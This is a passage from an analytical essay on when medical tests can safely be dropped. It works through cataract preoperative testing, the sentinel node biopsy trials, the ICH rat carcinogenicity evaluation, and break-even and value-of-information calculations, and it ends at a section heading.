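The complication rate in that example is close to the real one for cataract surgery, before which American doctors used to order routine tests. In *The value of routine preoperative medical testing before cataract surgery*, Schein, Katz and colleagues (2000) randomised 19,557 planned operations at nine centres. One group of patients had an electrocardiogram, a blood count, and measurements of salts, glucose and two markers of kidney function, while the other had none of these tests. Doctors took a medical history from every patient and did a physical examination.

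Both groups had 31.3 complications per 1,000 operations on the day of surgery and in the following week. Without testing, complications were slightly less common during the operation (19.2 against 19.7 per 1,000) and slightly more common afterwards (12.6 against 12.1). Schein and colleagues found no benefit from testing in any subgroup by age, sex, race, physical status or medical history. They concluded that routine testing "does not measurably increase the safety of the surgery".

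That conclusion includes no margin, but a reader can apply one. With about 9,600 operations in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends roughly 4.9 per 1,000 in either direction. The trial therefore easily rules out an increase of 1 percentage point, but only just rules out half a point. AHRQ's *Routine Preoperative Testing Before Cataract Surgery*, a summary from the US government agency that sponsored the trial, reports about 1.5 million such operations on Medicare patients in 1996. At that volume, an increase of half a point would mean about 7,500 more complications a year. Most would have been minor, since the most common events were treatment for high blood pressure and for an irregular heartbeat. This also means the trial compared minor events much better than serious ones. Hospital admissions, at under 1 per 1,000 operations, were too rare to compare.

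The trial was otherwise well protected against false reassurance. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, only 5.9% of patients crossed over to the other group, most of them from testing to no testing. AHRQ reports that the researchers also looked for operations that doctors had cancelled or postponed because of a test result, since a test could make surgery safer by stopping the most dangerous operations, which would then be missing from the complication count. They found no support for this idea. A clinicians' digest with the same title as AHRQ's, *Routine Preoperative Testing Before Cataract Surgery*, adds that the trial excluded anyone who had had a heart attack in the previous three months, so its result does not cover them.

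According to AHRQ, Schein and colleagues recommended ordering the tests only when the patient would have needed them even without surgery planned. AHRQ put the cost of routine testing at $150 million a year for Medicare, or about $100 per operation. Two smaller trials had similar results. The *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* cites a review of all three trials, with 21,531 patients, in which complications were similar with and without testing, but costs were 2.5 times as high with it. Many doctors continued to order the tests.

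### Sentinel node biopsy in early breast cancer

When breast cancer spreads, it often reaches the lymph nodes in the armpit first. Surgeons check for this by removing the sentinel nodes, the first ones that drain the tumour. If these contained cancer, surgeons used to remove the remaining armpit nodes in a second procedure. The ACOSOG Z0011 trial then showed that women with one or two positive sentinel nodes gained nothing from the second procedure if they also had radiotherapy and drug treatment. Once a positive result no longer led to that operation, surgeons had less reason to test the sentinel nodes.

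The biopsy itself also causes harm. *Patient-reported outcomes for the Intergroup Sentinel Mamma study (INSEMA)* followed women for 18 months after surgery. Those who had the biopsy reported more arm pain, swelling and stiffness at every visit than those who did not. This harm is a reason to accept a margin above zero, and it hardly applies to a blood test before cataract surgery.

*Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy vs No Axillary Surgery* (Gentilini, Botteri and colleagues, 2023) reported SOUND, the first of the modern trials. It enrolled women with tumours up to 2 cm and a clear ultrasound of the armpit at 18 hospitals in Italy, Spain, Switzerland and Chile. The main outcome was distant disease-free survival, meaning that a woman was alive and the cancer had not spread to distant organs. The investigators expected this to be true of 96.5% of women without the biopsy at five years, and set a margin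 of 2.5 percentage points. They converted the margin into a hazard ratio, which compares how fast bad events occur in the two groups. A fall from 96.5% to 94% corresponds to a ratio of 1.74 (ln 0.94 / ln 0.965), so the upper confidence limit had to be below that value.

They also accepted a one-sided error of 5% and 80% power, both looser than in the worked example. With these settings the formula gives about 670 women per arm, and they planned for 780. The worked example's stricter settings would have required about 1,140 per arm.

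At five years, distant disease-free survival was 98.0% without the biopsy and 97.7% with it. The hazard ratio was 0.84, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.54, so omitting the biopsy was noninferior. Because events were rarer than expected, even a hazard ratio of 1.54 would mean a loss of only about 1.2 percentage points in five-year distant disease-free survival.

The result is less secure than those figures suggest. It rests on about 40 distant metastases and deaths across both groups. A 95% interval, the more common choice, would have reached roughly 1.74, which was the limit. SOUND randomised 1,463 women, but Gentilini and colleagues included only 1,405 in what they call an intention-to-treat analysis. They left out 58 women who discontinued the assigned treatment, 39 of them in the group without surgery. The missing women outnumber the events, so their outcomes could have changed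 the conclusion.

SOUND is still more informative than any study of yield could have been, because it could show that most positive biopsies made no difference to the women over five years. The biopsy found cancer in the nodes of 13.7% of the women assigned to have it, and a researcher looking at yield alone would have kept the test. If chance balanced the groups, about 95 women in the other group had diseased nodes that nobody removed. Only five women in that group had a recurrence in the armpit as their first event.

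Some of the biopsy findings may still have affected treatment. Women who had the biopsy received chemotherapy more often (20.1%) than women who did not (17.5%). The difference was not statistically significant, but a rough 95% confidence interval includes up to 7 fewer courses per 100 women when the biopsy is omitted. Gentilini and colleagues acknowledge that SOUND may have been too small to detect such changes, and they limit their conclusion to women whose treatment would not depend on the biopsy result. They also plan a ten-year analysis because most of the women had hormone-sensitive cancers, which tend to recur late.

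INSEMA was nearly four times as large. *Axillary Surgery in Breast Cancer* (Reimer, Stachs and colleagues, 2024) reports its main results, and *Omission of Surgical Axillary Staging Noninferior To Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy* (European Society for Medical Oncology, 2025) describes them in detail. The investigators randomised 5,502 women in Germany and Austria, assigning four to the biopsy for every one assigned to no surgery. The outcome was invasive disease-free survival, which counts any invasive cancer and any death. Noninferiority required the upper confidence limit of the hazard ratio to be below 1.271 and five-year survival on this measure to be at least 85%. These two thresholds are consistent if the expected rate was 88%, which would make the margin 3 percentage points.

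Reimer and colleagues' main analysis was per-protocol, with 962 women in the no-surgery group and 3,896 in the biopsy group. After five years, 91.9% of the no-surgery group and 91.7% of the biopsy group were free of invasive disease. The hazard ratio was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.14), which allows for a loss of about 1.1 percentage points from omitting surgery. The analysis is based on 525 events, which makes it much firmer evidence than SOUND's.

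The combined outcome hides a difference in the opposite direction. Cancer returned in the armpit as the first event in 1.0% of women without the biopsy and 0.3% of women with it. Death was the first event in 1.4% and 2.4%, respectively. Skipping a biopsy is unlikely to prevent deaths, so the difference in deaths is probably mostly chance, but it more than offset the extra recurrences in the combined total. Reviewers should examine each component of such an outcome, starting with the one that a missed finding would most directly cause. Here, there was about one additional armpit recurrence per 140 women who skipped the biopsy, a risk many women might accept to avoid lasting arm problems.

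The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) changed its guideline in April 2025. *Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy in Early-Stage Breast Cancer* (Park, Somerfield and colleagues, 2025) drew on 11 randomised trials. According to OncoDaily's *ASCO Guideline update*, the guideline advises against a routine biopsy in women who are past the menopause and at least 50 years old, have a hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative tumour of up to 2 cm and grade 1 or 2, have a clear ultrasound of the armpit, and are having breast-conserving surgery. These limits are narrower than the entry rules of either trial. INSEMA, for example, took tumours up to 5 cm, although 90% of its patients were over 50 and few had large tumours. Doctors may still offer the biopsy to certain groups, including men, pregnant women and patients with obesity or earlier breast surgery, according to the abstract on the website of France's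 Institut national du cancer.

A surgeon can also perform the biopsy later. ESMO cites an editorial by Monica Morrow, a breast surgeon in New York, who suggests doing so if the removed tumour turns out to be larger or more aggressive than it had seemed. Few tests can be postponed in this way. For example, a blood test meant to be done before an operation is of no use afterwards.

A Dutch trial, BOOG 2013-08, reported its five-year results in December 2025. *5-year data back omission of sentinel lymph node biopsy* (Dela Cruz, 2026) gives regional recurrence-free survival in the per-protocol analysis as 94.2% without the biopsy and 96.6% with it, a difference of 2.35 points (95% interval 0.06 to 4.72). The interval excludes zero, so women without the biopsy did significantly worse on the main outcome by the usual standard, yet Dela Cruz writes of "no difference". Mauro's *Omitting Sentinel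 Lymph Node Biopsy Is Safe in Select Patients* also reports noninferiority, with 88 events among 824 women without the biopsy and 59 among 748 with it. Deaths may account for part of the gap, because the outcome normally counts them as well as recurrences, and The ASCO Post's *Regional Control Unchanged by Avoiding Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy* reports similar recurrence rates in both groups. A fourth trial, NAUTILUS, is due to report in 2027.

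### Loose margins, poor adherence and hidden substitutes

Given the interval that Dela Cruz reports, BOOG 2013-08 could pass only with a margin of nearly 5 points, which would allow about one additional bad outcome for every 20 women. Even SOUND's margin of 2.5 points was large, since the investigators expected 3.5% of women to have a bad outcome and the margin would have allowed 6%. Gentilini and colleagues estimate that about 500,000 women a year worldwide could skip the biopsy. Among them, an increase of 2.5 points would mean 12,500 more women with a distant recurrence or an early death. The observed results were much better than this, but a review panel should make this calculation before the trial starts, while the margin can still be changed.

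A loose margin also raises the chance of discarding a test that works. Suppose dropping a test would raise complications from 3% to 3.8%, or 800 more per 100,000 patients. A trial with a 2-point margin and 1,500 patients per arm would meet the criterion for dropping the test about 45% of the time. With a 1-point margin and 6,100 patients per arm, the chance falls to about 9%.

Poor adherence can also let a harmful removal pass, even in a trial with a sensible margin. If dropping a test raises the complication rate by 1.4 percentage points, the removal will almost never pass the trial with 6,100 patients per arm and a 1-point margin. If half the patients in the no-test group get the test elsewhere, the difference shrinks to 0.7 points, and the removal will pass about 15% of the time when patients are analysed in the groups they were randomised to.

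The second part of INSEMA, which concerned treatment, had the same problem. It assigned women with one to three clearly positive sentinel nodes to either full clearance of the armpit or no further surgery. *Axillary surgery in patients with sentinel node macrometastases* reports that 66 of the 243 women in the clearance group and 14 of the 242 in the other group were not treated as assigned. With those proportions, an analysis as randomised would show only about two-thirds of any true difference. The per-protocol analysis avoids this but leaves out 20.4% of the women, who may well have differed from the rest, so doing both analyses does not solve the problem.

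Another treatment can also partly make up for a missing test, even when nobody intends it to. Women in INSEMA had radiotherapy to the whole breast, which reaches part of the armpit. *Omission of Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy in Early-Stage Breast Cancer*, a review of these trials, reports that half of the 276 INSEMA patients checked had received at least 80% of the breast dose in the lowest part of the armpit. The radiation may have killed cancer in nodes that nobody examined. Doctors who later give such women less radiotherapy, as many would like to, cannot assume that INSEMA's result still holds. The ASCO Post's *ASCO Guideline Update Calls for Omission of SLNB in Select Patients* quotes Park as saying that the trials did not test leaving out the biopsy together with less radiation or less hormone treatment.

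### Written predictions and the two-year rat study

Regulators and drug companies agree on common testing rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Since 1997, its guideline S1B has recommended a two-year study in rats, and a second study in mice, for most drugs that people take for six months or more. Vahle, Dybowski and colleagues, who represented the drug industry in revising the guideline, write in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study and weight of evidence assessments* (2024) that each rat study uses 500 to 700 animals.

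An analysis of 182 past drugs had suggested that many of these two-year studies were redundant. The analysts selected drugs that had caused no suspicious tissue changes in shorter rat studies, no hormonal disturbance and no genetic damage. In the two-year study, 82% of these drugs produced no tumours, and the analysts doubted that the tumours in the remaining 18% were relevant to people. But they already knew the two-year results when they looked for the warning signs. The bone marrow studies in lymphoma had the same weakness, since the researchers reconstructed each treatment plan after the biopsy result was recorded.

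ICH tested the idea in a prospective evaluation that ran from 2013 to 2020. *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (Bourcier, McGovern and colleagues, 2024) describes it from the regulators' side. Each company with a rat study planned or under way wrote an assessment of its drug without using any interim results. The company predicted whether the rats would develop tumours, placed the drug in a risk category and stated what the rat study would add. The assessment was due within 18 months of the start of the study, a limit later shortened to 14 months. Regulators from up to five regions (the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada and Switzerland) then judged the assessment separately, without knowing the company or the compound. When the rat study ended, they classified its result before going back to the prediction.

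Companies submitted 49 assessments. The regulators excluded one because it contained interim data, and the final study report never arrived for three others, which left 45.

| Prediction | Companies | Regulators | Rat study result: tumours / none / unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably causes cancer in people, so the rat study adds nothing | 3 | 3 | 2 / 1 / 0 |
| Human risk uncertain, so the rat study adds value | 11 | 18 | 6 / 9 / 3 |
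| Tumours in rats only, by a mechanism irrelevant to people, so it adds nothing | 14 | 12 | 4 / 5 / 3 |
| No tumours in rats or people, so it adds nothing | 17 | 12 | 1 / 9 / 2 |

Companies thus classed 31 drugs as low-risk for people and considered the rat study unnecessary for them. At least one regulator agreed on 24 of these drugs (77%), which is enough for the table to count a drug as low-risk. All the regulators agreed on only 12. Dividing 12 by 45, Bourcier and colleagues estimate that companies could have skipped about 27% of the rat studies, which would have spared between 6,000 and 8,400 animals. However, companies chose which drugs to submit, and ICH had stressed that it particularly wanted cases where the rat study looked unnecessary, so the share among all new drugs could well be lower.

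One of the 12 unanimous predictions was wrong. The company and every regulator expected the heart drug in case 122 to cause no tumours, but it caused uterine cancer in rats at about twice the exposure expected in patients. The six-month study had already shown a marked increase in the weight of the uterus, but nobody had recognised this as a warning. Bourcier and colleagues now treat a rise in the weight of reproductive organs as a risk factor. This is sensible, but it is based on the same 45 cases, and no new set of predictions has tested whether it would identify similar drugs. With one error in 12, the true error rate could be as high as 34%.

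Unexpected tumours did not always count as a wrong prediction. Case 139, a sleeping drug, was expected to cause rat-specific liver and thyroid tumours, but it caused leukaemia and a different thyroid cancer instead. The regulators still considered the risk to people low, because the tumours appeared only at 66 to 72 times the exposure expected in patients. This argument is reasonable, but the regulators made it after seeing the result.

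Whether the rat study added value was even harder to test. In several cases, some regulators had written that the study would add nothing and others that it would be useful, and it then found no tumours. To the first group, this result confirmed that the study had been unnecessary, while to the second it was valuable because it resolved their doubts, so no clean result could have shown either group to be wrong. The test of added value would have been stronger if each regulator had also written down beforehand which findings would change the decision on the drug.

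The regulators were right to be stricter than the companies. In seven cases they unanimously rejected a company's claim that the rat study was unnecessary. Two of the seven studies found tumours, and a third gave an unclear result.

ICH published the new rule, an addendum called S1B(R1), in August 2022. A company may now replace the rat study with a written assessment of six factors: the biology of the drug's target, effects on other targets, tissue changes in long-term animal studies, hormonal effects, genetic damage and effects on the immune system. If the assessment shows that the drug is likely or unlikely to cause cancer in people, the rat study adds nothing. If the risk remains uncertain, the company should run the study. For a drug with a new kind of target, the company needs stronger evidence, such as rat data on a similar compound. Vahle and colleagues note that a company can decide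 to run the study without consulting regulators, so only a decision to skip it requires outside review. They expect companies and regulators to be cautious with the option at first.

### What each design costs and misses

A noninferiority trial requires many patients and a long time. SOUND began enrolling in 2012 and published in 2023, and it stopped short of its target because enrolment slowed once hospitals adopted the Z0011 findings. Patients in the no-test group also bear the risk of dropping the test before anyone knows how large that risk is. In the ICH evaluation, every rat study went ahead as usual, so nobody lost any protection during the research. The evaluation mostly required extra time from experts. Even so, nine years passed between the first notice and the final rule, not much less than the eleven years SOUND took.

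Only the trial measures what happens to people. It can show that a test that finds many real problems makes no difference to them, as with the sentinel node, or that a test that finds few prevents serious harm. But its outcome depends on everything that follows a result, so a test will look useless if doctors respond to a positive result with a useless treatment. A trial also misses harms that are rare or that appear after the follow-up ends.

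The prediction design compares experts' judgement with the test's results, so it cannot show whether the rat study was ever a good guide to human cancer. It also depends on the experts' view of which findings matter. When cases are few, it is a weak check on rare errors. By the rule of three, ICH would have needed about 60 unanimous predictions without a mistake to show that fewer than 1 in 20 were wrong. With unanimous predictions in 12 of every 45 assessments, that would have taken about 225 assessments.

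Hospitals could start with written predictions, which require few resources. Before the pathologist reports on a biopsy, the team would record the treatment it would give without the result, and which results would change that plan. If results often change the plan, investigators have little reason to ask patients to go without the test. If results rarely change it, investigators can run a trial of dropping the test, with a better idea of how many patients they need and which outcome a missed result would affect.

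## How strong the evidence for removal should be

Even a well-run study leaves some chance that dropping a test is a mistake. People who write testing protocols disagree about how small that chance has to be and who should have to prove it. Some want the evidence for removal to be at least as strong as the evidence for adoption, because a dropped test stops producing the data that would reveal the mistake. Others see no reason to keep a test that has never been shown to help anyone. A more cautious group would remove a test only after it is proved harmful.

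### Contradicted, unproven and novel practices

*Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) sets a different burden of proof for each of three categories. Contradicted practices are established ones that the best evidence shows to be ineffective or more harmful than helpful, and doctors should stop using them. Unproven practices are in use but have not been properly tested, and researchers should now test them. Novel practices are just entering use, so payers and regulators can still hold them back until the evidence is available.

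Their model for novel practices is a stent for narrowed arteries in the brain. The FDA allowed it onto the market in 2005 based on one uncontrolled study, which measured the width of the artery. From 2006, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid for it only within a randomised trial. In the trial's results, published in 2011, 14.7% of patients with the stent had a stroke or died within 30days, compared with 5.8% of patients on medical treatment. By then only a few hundred Americans had received the stent. Adding a test to a battery on these terms would produce the evidence needed to decide whether to keep it.

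Researchers who test established practices often contradict them. Prasad and Ioannidis cite a count of 1,344 articles, of which 363 tested standard care and 146 of those (40%) contradicted it. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 "medical reversals", about 24% of the trials of established practices in its sample. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in cancer journals, where the equivalent share was 13%. These figures don't measure how often medical practices fail in general, because researchers are more likely to test what they already doubt. They also include few medical tests. Only 9 of the 396 reversals concerned screening tests, and 6 concerned diagnostic instruments.

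### Reviving a contradicted practice

Doctors sometimes continue a practice after a trial contradicts it. In 2007 the COURAGE trial found that, for patients with stable angina, routinely opening narrowed heart arteries worked no better than starting with medical treatment. Use of the procedure in the United States fell by 13% within a month but had recovered by 2010. In a later trial, FAME 2, doctors measured blood flow to choose which arteries to open. Their patients needed fewer repeat procedures, but the trial found no difference in heart deaths, heart attacks or strokes. Prasad and Ioannidis calculate that doctors placed 10 stents to avoid one later procedure in FAME 2, compared with 12 in COURAGE, so the newer trial had added little.

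To stop such revivals, they propose that evidence for bringing back a contradicted practice, in whole or in part, should use outcomes and controls at least as rigorous as those of the study that contradicted it. Until someone produces that evidence, insurers could restrict payment and regulators could withdraw approval. Under this rule, a hospital that wanted to restore routine blood tests before cataract surgery would need a randomised trial that counted complications, not just evidence that the tests find abnormal results.

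The rule works only if the contradicting study was strong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list a British trial of yearly mammograms from about age 40 as a reversal. The trial randomised 160,921 women. After nearly 11 years, deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower among women offered screening, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the result was null but did not exclude a large benefit. The trial's final report, *Effect of mammographic screening from age 40 years on breast cancer mortality* (2020), found a reduction in deaths, concentrated in the first ten years, and suggested that screening from 40 instead of 50 could lower mortality. That evidence would satisfy the rule because it came from the same trial, but it appeared 14 years after the first result. A practice should therefore count as contradicted only when a study has excluded any benefit large enough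 to matter.

Requiring a randomised trial before restoring a dropped test is too strict when the test guards against rare disasters. If several patients die of a condition that the test would have caught, the hospital should restore the test without waiting for a trial.

### Proof at least as strong as for adoption

In *Sustainability in Health care by Allocating Resources Effectively (SHARE) 9*, Harris, Green and colleagues (2017) took the viewpoint of an Australian hospital network to review the literature on withdrawing practices. They write that evidence for removing a practice must be more persuasive than evidence for introducing one, and must show both that the practice does no good and that withdrawing it does no harm. They give resistance from staff and patients as the reason, because people mind losing something more than never having had something equally good. This is useful advice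 for persuading a hospital, but people's dislike of losing a test isn't evidence that the test works.

A better argument for requiring more evidence is that removing a test ends the collection of data that would show if the removal was a mistake, which makes the mistake harder to correct. How much more evidence to require depends on how useful the lost data would have been. A hospital can often keep collecting such data by continuing the test in a random sample of patients.

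Using the evidence for adoption as the standard for removal is also difficult because many tests were adopted on very little evidence. Harris and colleagues note that many practices now in use would not meet current standards for introduction. In a review that Prasad and Ioannidis cite, 48% of the American College of Cardiology's recommendations rested on expert opinion alone. If removal requires only as much evidence as the original adoption did, experts could remove such a practice on opinion too, much as the American Academy of Neurology did with the second brain-death examination. Hardly any removal could meet the standard that a new test would face today. According to Harris and colleagues, trials that question an accepted practice face ethical objections and have trouble finding money and participants.

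Demanding more proof also favours whoever benefits from the practice. Montini and Graham (2015), in *Entrenched practices and other biases*, replied to Prasad and Ioannidis with the history of radical mastectomy, the removal of the breast, chest muscles and armpit nodes. All but one of the trials comparing it with smaller operations found the smaller operation, sometimes combined with additional treatment, at least as good. Surgeons stood to lose income by switching, and for decades they had been the only specialists with a treatment to offer. Montini and Graham think surgeons gave the operation up more easily because they could perform a less drastic version instead. People who want to remove a test may likewise find it easier to offer a replacement than to win an argument about evidence.

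### No claim to stay without proof

The opposite rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep a test. This would push people who profit from a test to study it, which they have little reason to do while its place is secure. Applied strictly, the rule would also remove far too many tests. Prasad and Ioannidis cite an evaluation of Cochrane reviews in which the evidence could neither support nor refute 49% of interventions. They therefore want researchers to test unproven practices before anyone abandons them, starting with those that have the weakest evidence and cost the most. They also give priority to practices with documented harms or good alternatives.

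Tests would fare even worse than treatments under a strict rule, because few trials follow patients from a test to their later health. *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests* (Ferrante di Ruffano, Harris and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods of seven national bodies that assess medical technology. All seven prefer such trials, and five warn that they are uncommon. A rule that removed every test without such a trial would discard good tests along with bad ones.

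"Never shown to help" can also mean either that studies found no benefit or that nobody has looked for one. Researchers ran a trial of routine tests before cataract surgery and found no benefit, which is a reason to drop those tests. For many other tests, the lack of studies is only a reason to start one.

### Removal only after proof of harm

Many hospitals swab patients for antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and staff then wear gloves and gowns whenever they touch a known carrier. Prasad and Ioannidis treat this as a contradicted practice, because before-and-after comparisons had supported it but two randomised trials later failed to show a benefit. They criticise an editorial by Preeti Malani of the University of Michigan, which argued that the "likelihood of harm (more than clear evidence of benefit)" should decide whether hospitals adopt such measures. They take this to mean that hospitals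 would consider stopping the precautions only after someone had proved them harmful. They object that this standard inflates costs and distracts from more promising methods, such as treating every patient to clear the bacteria.

The trial that Malani was discussing supports them less than they suggest. *Universal glove and gown use and acquisition of antibiotic-resistant bacteria* (2013) randomised 20 intensive care units. Some used gloves and gowns for all patient contact, while the others, as NEJM Journal Watch explains, still used them for known carriers. The trial therefore tested whether to extend the precautions, and no unit stopped using them. According to Infection Control Today, it followed 26,180 patients and found no significant difference in how many acquired either of two resistant bacteria, though there was a borderline reduction in one of them, MRSA. Staff visited patients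 less often in the units that used gloves and gowns for everyone, but adverse events did not increase. On this evidence, a hospital could reasonably decide not to extend the precautions, but the trial gives it little reason to stop using them for carriers.

Malani's sentence was also about adopting a measure, and Prasad and Ioannidis extended it to stopping one. The Hospitalist's *Gloves and gowns just one part of strategy* quotes her as saying that best practices are "more nuanced" and that no single approach fits every unit. Whatever she intended, the standard Prasad and Ioannidis attack suits tests badly, because a test's false alarms, delays and expense are often spread so thinly that a study of patients' health may never detect them. If these smaller burdens count as harm, the question is whether they outweigh what the test contributes.

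### The break-even yield

A simple inequality compares the two. Keep the test if:

y × B > f × H + c

Here y is the incremental yield, B is the benefit of each unique detection, f is the rate of false positives that the rest of the battery would not have produced, H is the harm of each one, and c is the burden of testing one person. B, H and c must be in the same unit, usually the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health.

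Suppose a test produces 300 false positives per 10,000 patients, and each one reduces a patient's healthy life by 0.02 QALYs, or about a week. The total loss is 6 QALYs. If each unique detection gains 2 QALYs and the test imposes no other burden, it breaks even at 3 unique detections per 10,000 patients and does more harm than good below that.

The same figures determine how many patients a study with no unique detections needs to exclude the break-even yield. By the rule of three, n = 3B / (f × H + c). In this example that is 6/0.0006, or 10,000 patients. The table varies one assumption at a time and keeps the harm of a false positive at 0.02 QALYs.

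| Test | False positives per 10,000 | QALYs gained per detection | Burden per 10,000, in QALYs | Break-even detections per 10,000 | Patients needed with no finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 300 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 10,000 |
| Few false positives | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 100,000 |
| Burdensome test | 300 | 2 | 50 | 28 | 1,070 |
| Catastrophic condition | 300 | 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 200,000 |

A burden of 50 QALYs per 10,000 patients is less than two days of healthy life per patient, about the loss a painful procedure might cause. The calculation can also include money. If a health service values a QALY at $50,000, giving a $10 test to 10,000 patients costs the equivalent of 2 QALYs, which raises the break-even point in the worked example from 3 detections to 4.

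These sample sizes are cautious because they use the upper confidence bound. Someone who only wants the more likely answer can use the average estimate instead. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, that average is about 1/n after n patients with no finds, and it drops below the break-even yield after roughly 3,300 patients. Much of the disagreement about burden of proof is about whether to require 3,300 patients or 10,000. The larger number makes sense when wrongly removing a test would be worse, or harder to correct, than wrongly keeping it.

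The calculation values a QALY equally whoever gains or loses it. A second brain-death examination protects the patient being examined, but the delay it causes harms people waiting for organs. Many people would refuse to trade that patient's protection against the harm to others, and a panel that agrees with them should make the protection a condition of removal instead of including it in the calculation.

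### When another study is worth running

Prasad and Ioannidis recommend using value of information analysis to decide which trials to fund. This method estimates how much a study would improve decisions, on average, by reducing uncertainty, and compares that gain with the study's cost.

Suppose a hospital estimates from its data that the test in the worked example has an 80% chance of making 1 unique detection per 10,000 patients and a 20% chance of making 8. In the first case, keeping the test loses 4 QALYs per 10,000 patients (2 gained, 6 lost). In the second, it gains 10. The expected loss from keeping the test is therefore 1.2 QALYs per 10,000 patients (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10), so on current evidence the hospital should drop it.

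If the hospital could learn the true rate first, it would keep the test only in the case where keeping it gains 10 QALYs. That case has a 20% chance, so knowing the rate is worth 2 QALYs per 10,000 patients on average, and no study can be worth more. For a national service expecting 5 million patients before the test becomes obsolete, the limit is 1,000 QALYs, which could justify an expensive trial. A single hospital expecting 50,000 patients could gain at most 10 QALYs and should probably decide now.

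A real study provides imperfect information, but it can be nearly as valuable as perfect information. If the hospital examined another 10,000 patients and kept the test if it made four or more unique detections, it would wrongly drop a useful test about 4% of the time and wrongly keep a useless one about 2% of the time. The study would be worth about 1.9 QALYs per 10,000 later patients, compared with 2 for perfect information.

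A study helps the hospital decide whether to remove a test only if the result could change that decision. If the two possible rates were 1 and 2 per 10,000, the hospital would still not know the true one, but both are below the break-even yield, so it would make the same decision either way. The loss of data from continued testing would then not be an argument against removal. Prasad and Ioannidis also recommend favouring trials whose negative results would change what doctors do. They expect such changes to be easier for practices that doctors find cumbersome or unpleasant.

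### From accuracy to patient outcomes

The hardest number to find is usually B, the benefit of a detection, because studies of accuracy do not measure it. *GRADE Guidelines* (Schünemann, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) describes how to estimate it. Guideline panels that use GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence, treat a test's accuracy as a surrogate for patient outcomes. If no trial has compared outcomes with and without the test, the panel links several bodies of evidence. It first maps what doctors do after each result. It then combines the test's accuracy with the prevalence of the disease to estimate how many people will get true and false results. For each group, it looks for evidence on how well treatment works, what harm treatment does, and what happens to people whose disease goes untreated.

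A World Health Organization panel estimated the deaths that result from missed cases for two tests for precancerous changes of the cervix. The test for human papillomavirus (HPV) detects 95% of cases, and visual inspection with acetic acid detects 69%. Among a million women, of whom 20,000 have these changes, the HPV test would miss 1,000 cases. The panel assumed that the changes would persist in 700 of these women, that 2.5% of the 700 would develop cancer, and that 71% of the cancers would be fatal. That comes to about 12 deaths per 1,000 missed cases, so detecting 80 more cases would prevent at most about one death.

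Linked evidence is rated only as certain as the least certain link that is critical to the decision. The panel had high certainty about sensitivity but very low certainty about the effects of the main treatment, freezing the abnormal tissue, so it rated the evidence as a whole very low. Schünemann and colleagues expect most linked evidence to be rated low or very low, so a rule requiring high certainty would block nearly every decision about tests, including decisions to keep them.

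The harm of a false positive also depends on what doctors do next. People wrongly diagnosed with tuberculosis take drugs they do not need, and some have pneumonia or another disease that goes untreated and may kill them. A WHO panel recommended against using commercial antibody tests for tuberculosis and called the false positives unacceptable. In a case study from India, replacing sputum microscopy with these tests would have found 14,000 more cases and produced 121,000 more false positives. With the values from the worked example, the extra detections would gain 28,000 QALYs and the extra false positives would lose 2,420, a large net benefit. If each detection gains 2 QALYs, the panel's decision makes sense only if a false positive causes a loss of more than 0.23 QALYs, over ten times the figure in the example.

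Schünemann and colleagues allow a panel to judge a test on accuracy alone if it is at least as accurate as the alternative, identifies the same kinds of patients, and is cheaper, easier or safer. The equivalent condition for removing a test is that the rest of the battery flags the same people. In one of their examples, a guideline recommends omitting the skin-prick test for children who may be allergic to cow's milk if doctors are going to give every child a supervised dose of milk anyway. The recommendation is strong although the evidence is of low certainty, because the skin test result would not change the diagnosis.

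Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues found no consensus among the seven assessment bodies on how to link evidence when trials are missing. Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee accepts a shortened chain of evidence if the applicant claims that patients' health would be no worse, as someone proposing a removal usually does. But its guidance provides no method for showing that one test's accuracy is noninferior to another's.

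### What panels and campaigns rely on

Guideline panels often leave out evidence for most of the steps between a test and the patient's outcome. Researchers audited 15 guidelines on C-reactive protein (a blood marker of inflammation), colonoscopy, and exhaled nitric oxide (a breath test used in asthma). None of the guidelines reported evidence for every step, and most of the systematic reviews they reported were about accuracy. Guidelines that scored well for their methods did no better. Some panels may have discussed the consequences of testing without recording them, but then a later reviewer who wants to drop the test cannot check what benefit it was supposed to bring.

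Recommendations to stop using tests have similar gaps in their evidence. Choosing Wisely is a US campaign in which medical societies list tests and treatments that doctors should avoid. *Appraising the Evidence Supporting Choosing Wisely® Recommendations* (Admon, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) classified all 320 recommendations published up to August 2014 by the strongest source each one cited. For 70.3% this was a clinical guideline, and for 22.2% it was primary research, which included systematic reviews. Only 4.1% had a randomised trial as their strongest source, and 7.8% cited at best a case series, review article, opinion piece or similar.

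The figure of 70.3% is less reassuring than it looks, because Admon and colleagues ranked guidelines above trials regardless of the evidence behind the guidelines. They scored a random sample of 23 cited guidelines with a standard instrument, and the median score was 54.2% of the available points. At least a quarter scored 33.3% or less, and earlier users of the instrument had treated anything below 50% as deficient. In one case, the cited guideline did not directly address the practice the society wanted doctors to avoid. Admon and colleagues caution that the societies may have considered more evidence than they cited. A hospital can still use the campaign's lists to choose which tests to examine, but it should check the cited sources before dropping a test.

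### Cheap, burdensome and catastrophe-preventing tests

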